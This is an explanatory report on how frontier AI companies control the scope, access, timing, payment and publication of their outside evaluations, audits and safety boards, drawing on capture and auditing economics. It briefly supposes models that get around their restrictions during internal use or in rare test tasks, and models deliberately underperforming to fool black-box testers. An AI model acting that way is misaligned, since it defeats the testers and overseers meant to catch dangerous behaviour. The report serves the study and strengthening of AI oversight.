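# Oversight of AI companies that the company itself can start, limit or stop

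## What does it mean for a company to control its own oversight?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Testing organisations, auditors, safety boards and public authorities, among others, examine these companies. Much of this oversight is unusual because the company under examination sets the terms. It decides whether to allow an examination, and usually also who carries it out, what they look at and what the public gets to read. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that the companies largely control the whole process, including how people interpret the results.

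Companies in some other industries have less control over their own oversight. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that Boeing would not be the only party to decide whether a plane with a structural problem could fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes outside verification of AI, so the article is advocacy. It also slightly overstates how independent oversight is in other industries, since listed companies choose and pay their own auditors.

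A company could control every decision about its own oversight and make each one well, but people outside the company would have a hard time telling whether it had.

### Three arrangements

An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In evaluation by invitation, the company asks an evaluator to test a model, often shortly before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline. By default, they get models that are ready for the public, with deeper access when a test requires it.

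A safety board is a standing group that reviews a company's safety decisions, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its nonprofit's board. The company or its directors typically write the safety board's charter, appoint its members and supply the documents it reads. Unlike an evaluator, a safety board may have formal authority to delay a release, but that authority comes from the charter, which the company's directors can often change.

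In the third arrangement, which is the most familiar from finance, a company chooses and pays an auditor to check its claims and practices against a standard. They typically set the scope of the audit and the level of engagement by contract, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes.

People often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably, and one organisation can do both jobs, but the work differs. An evaluator produces new facts, for example by finding that a model can complete 40 out of 100 hacking tasks. An auditor might instead check whether the company's own test records support its claim that the model is safe to release. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls these fact generation and evidence analysis, and doubts that the same organisation needs to do both. He complains that the literature keeps conflating them, citing *Frontier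 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) as an example. *Frontier AI Auditing* combines the two on purpose: its auditor would verify a company's claims and also evaluate the company's systems and practices against standards. The distinction matters here because the company controls something different in each case. Evaluators need the model, while auditors need the records, and a company that selects those records influences what the audit can find.

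### The points of control

A point of control is a decision about oversight that the company under examination can make alone. There are nine of them.

- Starting the scrutiny: whether any examination happens. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026 when, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks, no one was forcing it to.
- Choosing the overseer: who does the examining. A company passes over the evaluator that criticised its last model and invites another.
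- Setting the scope: which systems, dangers and questions the overseer looks at. A company asks for tests of biological risk and leaves out hacking.
- Granting access: what the overseer may see and use. The tester gets the finished product but not the version without safeguards.
- Setting the timing: when the work starts and how long it lasts. The model reaches the evaluator nine days before launch.
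- Paying: where the overseer's money comes from. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports.
- Approving publication: who can cut or block the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over this, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).
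- Acting on the result: whether a finding changes anything. An evaluator advises a delay and the company launches on schedule.
- Ending the relationship: whether the overseer can come back. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

The table shows who usually holds each decision where no law has changed the position. Individual agreements vary.

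| Point of control | Evaluation by invitation | Safety board the company created | Auditor the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the scrutiny | Company | Company, when it founds the board | Company |
| Choosing the overseer | Company | Company, through its directors | Company |
| Setting the scope | Company picks the model and the risk areas; evaluator often picks the methods | Company, through the charter | Company, by contract; a standard may fix part of it |
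| Granting access | Company | Mostly company, even where the charter promises information | Company |
| Setting the timing | Company | Mostly company, since its release schedule drives the agenda | Company, by contract |
| Paying | Company, though some evaluators refuse the money | Company | Company |
| Approving publication | Company, through a right of review | Company | Company, by contract |
| Acting on the result | Company | Shared, if the board can delay a release | Company |
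| Ending the relationship | Company | Company, by changing the charter or the members | Company, by not renewing |

A company does not need all nine to control its oversight, because control over scope can be enough on its own. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, asks, among other things, that evaluators keep full editorial control over what they write. That would remove the company's control over publication but do much less to limit its control over scope.

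### How a true report can mislead

Suppose a company about to launch a model asks an evaluator only whether the public version helps a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator tests that version for two weeks with the safeguards on, and the model refuses nearly every request. The evaluator writes that in its tests the public version gave beginners no meaningful help. The company approves the text unchanged.

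Meanwhile, the company's own engineers have spent three months using an earlier version without those safeguards. That version writes and runs code on their research machines, and has twice got around a restriction to finish a task. Nobody asked the evaluator about any of this. On launch day, the company announces that independent experts tested the model before release. A reasonable reader takes this to mean that someone outside the company looked at the main dangers.

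The evaluator was competent and honest, and every sentence in its report is true. The announcement is also true. The company created the false impression weeks earlier, when it chose the question the evaluator would answer.

The story is invented, but its elements are ordinary. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may come earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Apollo has a stake in this point because it is an evaluator that wants a place inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues call the reader's mistake an abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part that gives too little information to do so.

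*AI auditing* (2024) recounts that HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring, commissioned an audit of its own system and decided what the audit would cover. The audit covered one narrow use, and HireVue presented the result as showing that it had done nothing wrong, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). Critics call this audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, uses the term for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system.

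A report can guard against this by listing what it left out. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to come with a statement of the version and use it covers and what was excluded. That would help careful readers, but it would help less when a launch announcement reduces a forty-page report to one line.

### What capture is, and what only looks like it

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of the party it oversees instead of the interests it exists to protect. The evaluator in the story was not captured. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for alleging it. The accuser should offer an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift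 and plausibly caused some of it. An outcome that suits the industry is weak evidence of capture, since it can also result from drift, coincidence, mistakes or a policy that also serves the public.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the oversight, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the oversight were abolished or completely replaced.

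In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to fight the new federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that as the commission aged, it would "take the business and railroad view of things." The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected regulatory capture, though scholars have often quoted it since as proof that capture happens.

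An overseer that lacks skill can look captured, because it too lets bad things pass. A definition from accounting helps here. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite the economist DeAngelo, who in 1981 defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. In symbols:

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

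Imagine one auditor who finds 90% of breaches and reports half of those, and another who finds half and reports 90%. Each reports 45 breaches in every hundred. From outside they look identical, but the first has a problem of loyalty and the second needs training. (Real cases are messier, since a captured auditor may also stop looking very hard.)

Missing information also lowers the first probability, and the company directly affects this by controlling access. The literature does not clearly separate missing information from capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) discusses agencies that act in good faith but depend on the industry for facts they cannot check, and it quotes a scholar who counts this as part of a "capture dynamic." The distinction still seems worth making because the remedies differ. An overseer that only lacked information will report what it finds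 once it has the full records, but a captured overseer will not.

Honest agreement is the hardest thing to distinguish from capture. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US bank regulators repeatedly took the banks' side, and Kwak admits that it is hard to prove this went against the public interest as people could have known it then. Reasonable economists defended deregulation, and a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. Yet he also argues that regulators can absorb an industry's outlook from the people they spend time with, without bribes and without noticing. An overseer who sincerely agrees with a company may therefore still be captured. The test is whether the overseer would have reached the same view on the same evidence without the relationship. A single report can rarely show this. A long run of judgements that all favour the same side is better evidence, and a comparison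 in which the relationship changes but the facts do not is better still.

### The companies' case for keeping control

Some of the companies' reasons for keeping these decisions are good, but they support only particular controls.

Trade secrets are the most common reason given for limiting disclosure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter audits, agree that many details are legitimately confidential. This justifies non-disclosure agreements and the removal of specific facts from a public report, but not a veto over its conclusions. OpenAI's contract excerpts cover much more than trade secrets, treating the outputs of unreleased models and the work testers produce with those models as confidential. Kalkar and colleagues would not let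 a company use confidentiality to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings.

When secrecy means an overseer can publish only a conclusion and not the facts behind it, readers have to rely on the overseer's character. A company that makes a strong case for confidentiality therefore weakens its own case for picking the overseer.

Companies have reason to control how outsiders access unreleased models, because theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material and to receive only the minimum information necessary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls leaks by outsiders unlikely but possible. This risk justifies vetted staff, supervised rooms and narrow permissions, but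 not refusing access that a safety test needs. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* makes this last point its leading recommendation.

Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. This is the strongest reason for having someone review a report before it is published. It justifies removing the method, but not the statement that the safeguards failed. Whoever makes the cuts also does not have to work for the company.

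Speed is a fair concern because thorough testing takes staff time and computing power, and few organisations can do it well. A company can reasonably save the deepest tests for its most capable models and ask for an agreed deadline. But the company knows its release plans long before the evaluator does, so it is mostly responsible if the evaluator ends up with only nine days.

Another argument for company control is that few laws require outside scrutiny. Of the five US state laws that Kalkar and colleagues list as enacted by October 2026, only one requires large frontier developers to undergo outside audits, and those begin in 2028. Where the law doesn't require scrutiny, the company has to invite it, and may decide not to if that means losing all control. This is a serious practical argument, and it explains why companies hold the power to start and end the scrutiny and why evaluators accept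 terms they dislike. But it is a weak justification, because it describes what a company is allowed to do, not what it should do. It also doesn't extend to publication, because once a company tells the public that outsiders checked its model, people rely on that check whether or not any law required it.

Whether the company alone should decide how to act on the result is a different question. The company is responsible for its product and knows it best, and the Frontier Model Forum insists that outside assessment complements internal safety work and does not replace it. But the company also has an interest in launching. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, which is a reason to give someone else a say in the decision.

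Companies' case for control is weakest when it comes to choosing and paying their assessors. They pay today largely because nobody else has offered to. The Frontier Model Forum argues that assessors vary in quality and need careful selection. No doubt they do, but a regulator could select them, or a central fund could pay them, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposed years before most of the current arrangements existed.

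## Why would an overseer go easy on a company it depends on?

An overseer that writes a critical report about a company risks losing future work there, while the benefits of the report go mostly to other people. Economists have long studied this problem in regulators and accountants, and much of their reasoning also applies to overseers of AI companies.

### Where the pressure comes from

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He explained that the industry has more reason than citizens to follow what regulators do. A rule that earns an industry millions may cost each citizen a few dollars, so the industry organises and the citizens never look into it.

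Some of Stigler's evidence came from limits on the size and weight of trucks, which every US state had in the early 1930s. The railroads wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their freight. Stigler found tighter limits in states where the railroads' average haul was short, because trucks competed with them most on short hauls. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

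People now identify the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He also overclaimed, according to a later assessment in ProMarket, whose main example is his line about acquired regulation. In the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), even rules that improve health or safety can favour large firms, because small ones struggle to pay for compliance. Costly AI audits could likewise favour the largest developers, even if every auditor were honest.

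Economists had long criticised the federal railroad commission that Olney wrote about in 1892 for siding with the railroads. Stigler thought this was like criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that to get a different commission, people would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers."

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out DeAngelo's 1981 explanation of what gives a client a hold over its auditor. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business, and later years cost less. Firms competing for a new client therefore bid below their first-year cost and expect to earn the money back from later fees. If the client leaves, the auditor loses those later earnings, which economists call client-specific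 quasi-rents.

DeAngelo also argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason not to go easy on any one of them, because they may leave if they find out. She concluded that larger audit firms would be more independent, since they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein call this argument mechanistic and object that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve. AI evaluators may depend on their clients even without a learning curve. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

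Jean Tirole's 1986 model of organisations added the possibility of a deal between the supervisor and the person being supervised. An owner hires a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor may or may not find proof, and can hide proof but not forge it. A worker who finds the job easy wants to hide this and can offer the supervisor something for staying silent. To prevent the deal, the owner has to make honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as what the worker would offer for silence.

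When an AI company hires its own evaluator, it acts as both the owner who hires the supervisor and the worker being supervised. The public wants an honest report but has no contract with the evaluator and offers it nothing, so nobody competes with what the company can offer for a lenient one. The company doesn't have to offer cash, since an invitation to test the next model would be enough.

A supervisor can also agree to stop looking for evidence, so there is never any to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and finds that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Testing a frontier model for dangerous behaviour takes weeks of skilled work and may turn up nothing, so that finding probably doesn't apply.

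### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious flaw and must choose between a candid report and a softened one. Continued access to the company's models is worth 100 to the evaluator, in arbitrary units. A candid report raises the chance of losing that access by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 30, but it also adds 10 to the evaluator's reputation, so the net expected loss is 20. A softened report has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would mean a loss of 80, so its expected loss is 16.

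Candour pays when:

reputation gained + (chance of exposure × cost of exposure) > added chance of losing access × value of access

The left side is 10 + 16 = 26 and the right side is 30, so the overseer benefits from softening. The table changes one term at a time. A backcheck is a repeat inspection by a second party to check whether the first inspector reported truthfully.

| Change | Reputation gained plus exposure avoided | Expected loss of access | What pays |
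|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 16 = 26 | 30 | Softening |
| Backchecks raise the chance of exposure to 50% | 10 + 40 = 50 | 30 | Candour |
| Guaranteed access cuts the added risk of loss to 5 points | 26 | 5 | Candour |
| Five equal clients, each worth 20 | 26 | 6 | Candour |

Any one of the changes would make candour the better choice for the overseer, and so would much smaller ones. For example, a chance of exposure above 25% is enough. Small changes suffice partly because the starting numbers are so close. Nobody has measured the real numbers, and the gap between them could be far wider.

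The last row is the most fragile because it assumes that a candid report about one company puts only that company's business at risk. If the other four read the report and decide that the evaluator is too risky to hire, all 100 is at risk again and the expected loss returns to 30. With so few frontier developers, an evaluator would also struggle to find five equally important clients.

Control over publication affects two terms. If the company can keep the report confidential, the evaluator gains no public reputation for candour, and the chance that anyone exposes a softened version might fall to 5%. The left side then drops from 26 to 4, while the right side stays at 30. The company doesn't have to threaten the evaluator, as long as the evaluator believes that a harsh report makes the next invitation less likely.

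### What silence should tell a reader

The evaluator in the illustration does publish a report, but a company can also respond to a bad result by making sure no report appears. Economic theory suggests that this shouldn't help the company.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller does best by telling buyers everything. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. Buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, so they take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

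Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport it. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism." If the buyer has time for only a few facts, Milgrom's salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst one shown. A reader could treat a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, the same way if the company chose which results to include.

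These results depend on strict conditions. The facts have to be easy to state and check, like a number of apples. "This model is safe" is closer to one of Grossman's counterexamples, a doctor who claims to be the best in the world. The seller also has to lack a good reason for keeping quiet, whereas an AI company may have real trade secrets to protect. And the buyer has to know that there is something to disclose. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he leaves it to others to explore the case where buyers can't.

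This last condition no longer holds if a company has the right to a silent exit, meaning it can leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. In another invented case, an assessor invites ten companies, and all of them start. Six are sound and four are not, and the assessor judges every one correctly. Three of the unsound companies expect an unfavourable report and leave silently. The assessor publishes seven reports, six of them favourable, so readers see a pass rate of 86% when the true figure is 60%, even though every published report is accurate and the assessor softened none of them.

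Readers can't correct for this by distrusting companies that have no report. Suppose thirty more companies never had an assessment, and 60% of those are sound too. The public sees 33 companies with no report, of which 18, or about 55%, are sound. A missing report is therefore little evidence against a company, because readers can't tell the three that left from the thirty that were never assessed.

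If the assessor publishes a list of every company it invited, readers can again draw conclusions from missing reports. They would see ten names and seven reports, and a sceptical reader who counted the missing three as failures would get a pass rate of 60%. The list would also give a sound company that left for an innocent reason, such as a merger, an incentive to explain itself or finish the assessment. This works only if the assessor publishes the names before any results come in and no company has the right to remove its name later. If the company invites the assessor instead, the equivalent is a public list of every assessment that begins. Neither list would reveal that a company had kept awkward questions out of the scope.

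### When other forces are strong enough

So far the theory makes honest oversight look unlikely, yet plenty of auditors do report bad news about the clients who pay them.

Concern for its reputation is one reason an overseer might stay strict with a company it depends on. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises the standard model, by the economists Klein and Leffler, in which sellers keep quality high to protect the profits they expect later. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether concern for reputation outweighs dependence on fees. They studied local offices of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms, because one client can matter a great deal to an office. Every client made up less than 0.2% of the total client sales its firm audited nationally, but the average client made up about 8% of its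 office's total.

The sample covered 6,747 US companies in the 1996 fiscal year. Of the 2,439 that were losing money or running short of cash, 224 received a formal warning from their auditors that they might not survive. Audit offices were more likely to give this warning to their most important clients, the opposite of what would be expected if dependence had dominated. In a broader sample, those clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings.

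This is good evidence against the crude version of the theory, but Reynolds and Francis estimated each client's importance from its sales rather than actual fees, and assumed that offices judged their smaller clients objectively. Francis also held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms, and sent the paper to the US securities regulator while it was considering new restrictions on auditors. The KPMG connection is awkward for a paper on this subject, though it doesn't make the result wrong. Experiments that change who pays the inspector are a more direct test, and economists have run one on pollution auditors in India.

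The auditors in the study also had a lot to fear from lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. A soft report on an AI model rarely produces a loss that anyone can measure and sue over. If the model never causes a disaster, perhaps nobody will find out that the report was soft.

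Concern for its reputation is enough to keep an overseer strict when failures come to light fairly soon and people can trace them to the overseer. It also helps if the company needs an overseer that readers trust. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work in which managers hire well-known auditors because investors believe them, which gives those auditors some bargaining power. A company that only wants to announce that outside experts tested its model can choose a more lenient evaluator.

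Professional norms can make people reluctant to soften a report even when nobody would catch them. In the worked example, softening the report is worth only 4 more than being candid, so an evaluator that puts a value of 5 on its honesty writes the candid report. In the confidential version the difference is 26, so the same evaluator softens it. Norms hold up better when someone enforces them, such as a licensing body that can end an auditor's career regardless of what the client thinks. AI evaluation is a young field, and its norms still rest largely on evaluators' statements about themselves, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter.

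Commercial pressure can also change what counts as a good audit. According to Smith Business Insight's *Client Confusion*, the auditing profession increasingly uses "client satisfaction" as a measure. The magazine also describes an experiment in which researchers encouraged experienced auditors to take the perspective of either the client or their own firm. The researchers also varied the pressure, so that some clients only mentioned that they were in merger talks, while others openly asked the auditor to waive further corrections and tied the auditor's future work to the deal. The magazine concludes that aiming for client satisfaction impairs an auditor's judgement.

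With donor funding, the company has no fee to withhold, but it can still withdraw access. If a fee makes up 40 of the 100 in the worked example and donors replace it, the company can take away only 60. The expected loss from candour then falls to 18, and the evaluator does better by being candid. But if donors give because the evaluator can test unreleased models, losing access would mean losing their money too, and the whole 100 would be at stake again. Donor funding works best when it runs for several years and would continue if a company shut the evaluator out. Donors can also have interests of their own, such as shares in an AI company or a preference for alarming reports.

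### Capture without a bargain

An overseer can also go easy on a company without deciding to, because it no longer sees a problem. Kwak describes three ways this can happen to bank regulators. People more readily accept the views of those they identify with, look up to or know personally.

An evaluator's staff and a company's safety researchers may well have similar training and friends in common. A tester who has worked alongside the company's team for a year might watch a model get around a restriction and record it as a known quirk, because the team has seen it many times and calls it that. The tester hasn't hidden anything. In DeAngelo's terms, the tester has become less likely to discover a problem but is just as likely to report one after discovering it.

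The prospect of a job at the company can also make an overseer lenient. Stigler suspected that legislators took much of their reward indirectly, for example through business for their law firms, and a retrospective in ProMarket (2021) mentions later employment as another reward an industry can offer. These arrangements are bargains, or close to it, but a tester who might apply for a job at the company next year has a reason to avoid embarrassing the people who will read the application even if the company has promised nothing.

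Hiring can also bring the views of a company and its evaluator closer together without anyone changing their mind. The company recruits the testers it found reasonable, and the evaluator recruits from the company because few other people have worked with such large models. After several years, each side employs people who mostly agree with the other.

The prospect of a job at the company could also make testers tougher instead of softer. If the company wants to hire people who are good at finding flaws, an ambitious tester has a reason to find them and write them up. The effect depends on what the company rewards when it hires, which outsiders seldom know.

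Raising the penalty for a softened report would do little, because the overseer believes the report is candid. A backcheck could still catch the problem if the person doing it comes from outside the overseer's circle.

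## Who decides whether outsiders test a model, and when?

An overseer can be lenient with a company only after the company has given it access. Companies have nearly always decided for themselves whether to let outsiders test a model before its release. The US and UK governments now have their own testers, but they too mostly depend on the companies' agreement.

### From GPT-4 to late 2026

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen. In the first half of 2023, METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their public release.

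In 2024, critics who reviewed the companies' public statements found no sign that METR had been given early access to any model since. The only recent case they found of a company sharing an unreleased model with an outside evaluator was Google DeepMind giving the UK's AI Safety Institute limited access. The companies did use red-teamers, experts who try to make a model misbehave, but the critics thought this was a poor substitute. They estimated that a red-teamer spends about ten hours with a model, while an evaluator uses tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop.

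By late 2026, early testing by outsiders had become routine at OpenAI and Anthropic. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, was still asking for early access in 2024. In April 2026 it tested two versions of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it. Six US companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

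### The government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangers to national security. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports, and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements too. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

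The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Companies often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, which is deeper access than OpenAI gives private testers by default. But the companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. A company that found a dangerous ability in its model could decline the test and release the model anyway.

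An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to some models but doesn't require it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no compulsory licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs officials to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers would give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, testers aren't guaranteed any particular amount of time. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

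Outsiders can't check what the companies have agreed to under the order. The White House planned to show its finished testing framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It still hadn't published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The US government has held up models without using the testing agreements. In June 2026 the administration used a Commerce Department directive to block Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our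 preferred long term model," according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A company that volunteers a model for testing therefore gives information to a government that may find another way to stop the launch, which could make companies less willing to volunteer.

CAISI's own independence is also in doubt. The White House recently asked the agency's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which uses the agency's new name, CAISSI.

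The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also tests models by agreement. After the UK's AI safety summit in 2023, government press releases reported that companies had committed to share models before release. Critics who looked for the commitment couldn't find anything specific. UK AISI still got access, and RUSI counts 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. The institute can't delay a release either. It reports its results to the company, which decides what to do with them. The institute's paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science of evaluation is too young for outside evaluators to certify any model as safe.

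### How long evaluators get

The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect testing times from system cards and METR's reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The list leaves out the many models with no published testing time. The table shows the clearest cases.

| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
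| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | A week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
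| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testers spend some of this time setting up the tests, checking the results and writing them up. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025 and had preliminary findings ready by November 14. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice." Red-teamers have sometimes had much longer. OpenAI gave them roughly two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024.

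The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close to this. METR received it on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before the launch, and spent three weeks evaluating it. UK AISI had 3 days to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6.

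### What a short or shallow test misses

UK AISI sorts its tests into three tiers. The lightest are automatic and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The middle tier takes one to two weeks, and staff work by hand to draw out what the model can do. The deepest tests take several weeks and can include experiments on whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. Three working days are enough only for the lightest tier, and the institute has low confidence that such tests reveal the most a model can do.

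Preparing before a model arrives helps testers a little. UK AISI designs its tests and drafts its reports in advance so that staff can start at once. This works for known dangers, but not for behaviour that nobody has designed a test for yet. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and 26, 2026, and Anthropic launched the model on February 5. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

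Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a short test. Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions in one task out of every thousand, and an evaluator can run 500 independent tasks a week. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is then:

one week: 1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

four weeks: 1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

The numbers are invented, but any behaviour this rare would cause the same problem. A company that runs a model on millions of tasks would see it thousands of times.

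More time doesn't help if the evaluator has a version of the model that can't show the behaviour being tested. A model with its safeguards on may refuse every dangerous request, so the evaluator learns little about what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the model. UK AISI therefore asks for a version trained only to be helpful, as well as the version the public will get. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow task. Finally, it asks for the company's internal test results, so that it can check whether its own results are suspiciously low.

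RUSI describes the depth of access on a scale from black-box access, where the evaluator sends questions and sees only the answers, to white-box access, which includes the model's weights, training data and development documents. A black-box tester would struggle to tell whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own tests. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. The same must be true of an outside evaluator's results after a week of testing with fewer tools. Finding a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model is free of them.

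### Wording that leaves the decision with the company

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing," and only "when available and feasible." OpenAI decides whether these conditions are met. A similar condition applies to outside tests of its safeguards, and its internal Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to ask independent experts for their opinion.

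OpenAI's example of a reason for deeper testing is a worrying result in its own Capabilities Report, which summarizes its internal tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the report looks reassuring, and OpenAI sees no need for the outside test that might have caught the mistake.

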